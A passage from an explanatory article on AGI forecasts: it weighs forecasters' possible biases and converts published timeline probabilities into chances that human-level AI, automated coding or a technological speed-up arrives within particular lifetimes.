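Other forecasters have more obvious interests. Hassabis and Legg work for a company that sells AI, and near dates attract investors and staff. The AI Futures Project wants the industry to pause, and an early date makes a pause look more urgent. Sceptics such as Marcus have reputations that depend on AI's failures. A less obvious source of bias is who gets surveyed. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled 59 people at a February 2026 meeting on existential risks, and their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. But as one commenter objected, people who don't think AGI is imminent rarely go to such meetings.

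None of this shows that a forecast is wrong. By Todd's scoring, the company leaders with the clearest financial interest forecast more accurately than the superforecasters, who had none. A deeper problem, according to Sarma and colleagues, is that hardly any long-range forecasts of AGI have reached their target dates. People who accurately predict AI test scores a year ahead may still know little about what AI will be like in 2050.

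### From dates to lifetimes

Forecasters usually publish probabilities for only two or three dates, so estimating the chance for another year requires an assumption about the shape of the probability curve. We assume that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, which allows for some very long waits. In the 2023 survey, for example, researchers gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2027 and 50% by 2047, or 4 and 24 years after they answered. A curve fitted to those two points gives about 40% by 2041.

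| Milestone and source | By 2041 (Greene) | By 2066 (a 40-year-old) | By 2106 (a newborn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated coding (Lifland, August 2026) | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Human-level machine intelligence (2023 survey, every task) | 40% | 65% | 80% |
| Every occupation automatable (same survey) | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| Dramatic speed-up of world technology (2016 and 2023 surveys combined) | 20% | 50% | 70% |

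The last row comes closest to a forecast of a singularity. It adds the wait for human-level machine intelligence, taken from the every-task question, to the researchers' 2016 answers about what would follow. They gave a 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years and an 80% chance within thirty. A dramatic speed-up is a weaker condition than progress that people can't keep up with, so the figures for a singularity should be lower. But the researchers answered before the advances of 2026, and those surveyed later missed the date for mathematics by 28 years.

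The wording of the question matters a great deal for all three lifetimes. A newborn has an 80% chance of living to see human-level machine intelligence under one wording and 45% under the other, though the two describe nearly the same event. Greene's chance falls by a larger proportion, more than half. LEAP's median of 2050 gives a similar but less detailed result, since it is nine years after Greene's horizon and well within the other two.

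Forecasters who give early dates also allow for very late ones. In January 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland published forecasts for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people. According to a comment on the same survey of AI safety leaders, Kokotajlo's 80% range was 2027 to 2195 and Lifland's was 2028 to 2165. Both therefore left at least a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence would not arrive within the lifetime of a child born this year.
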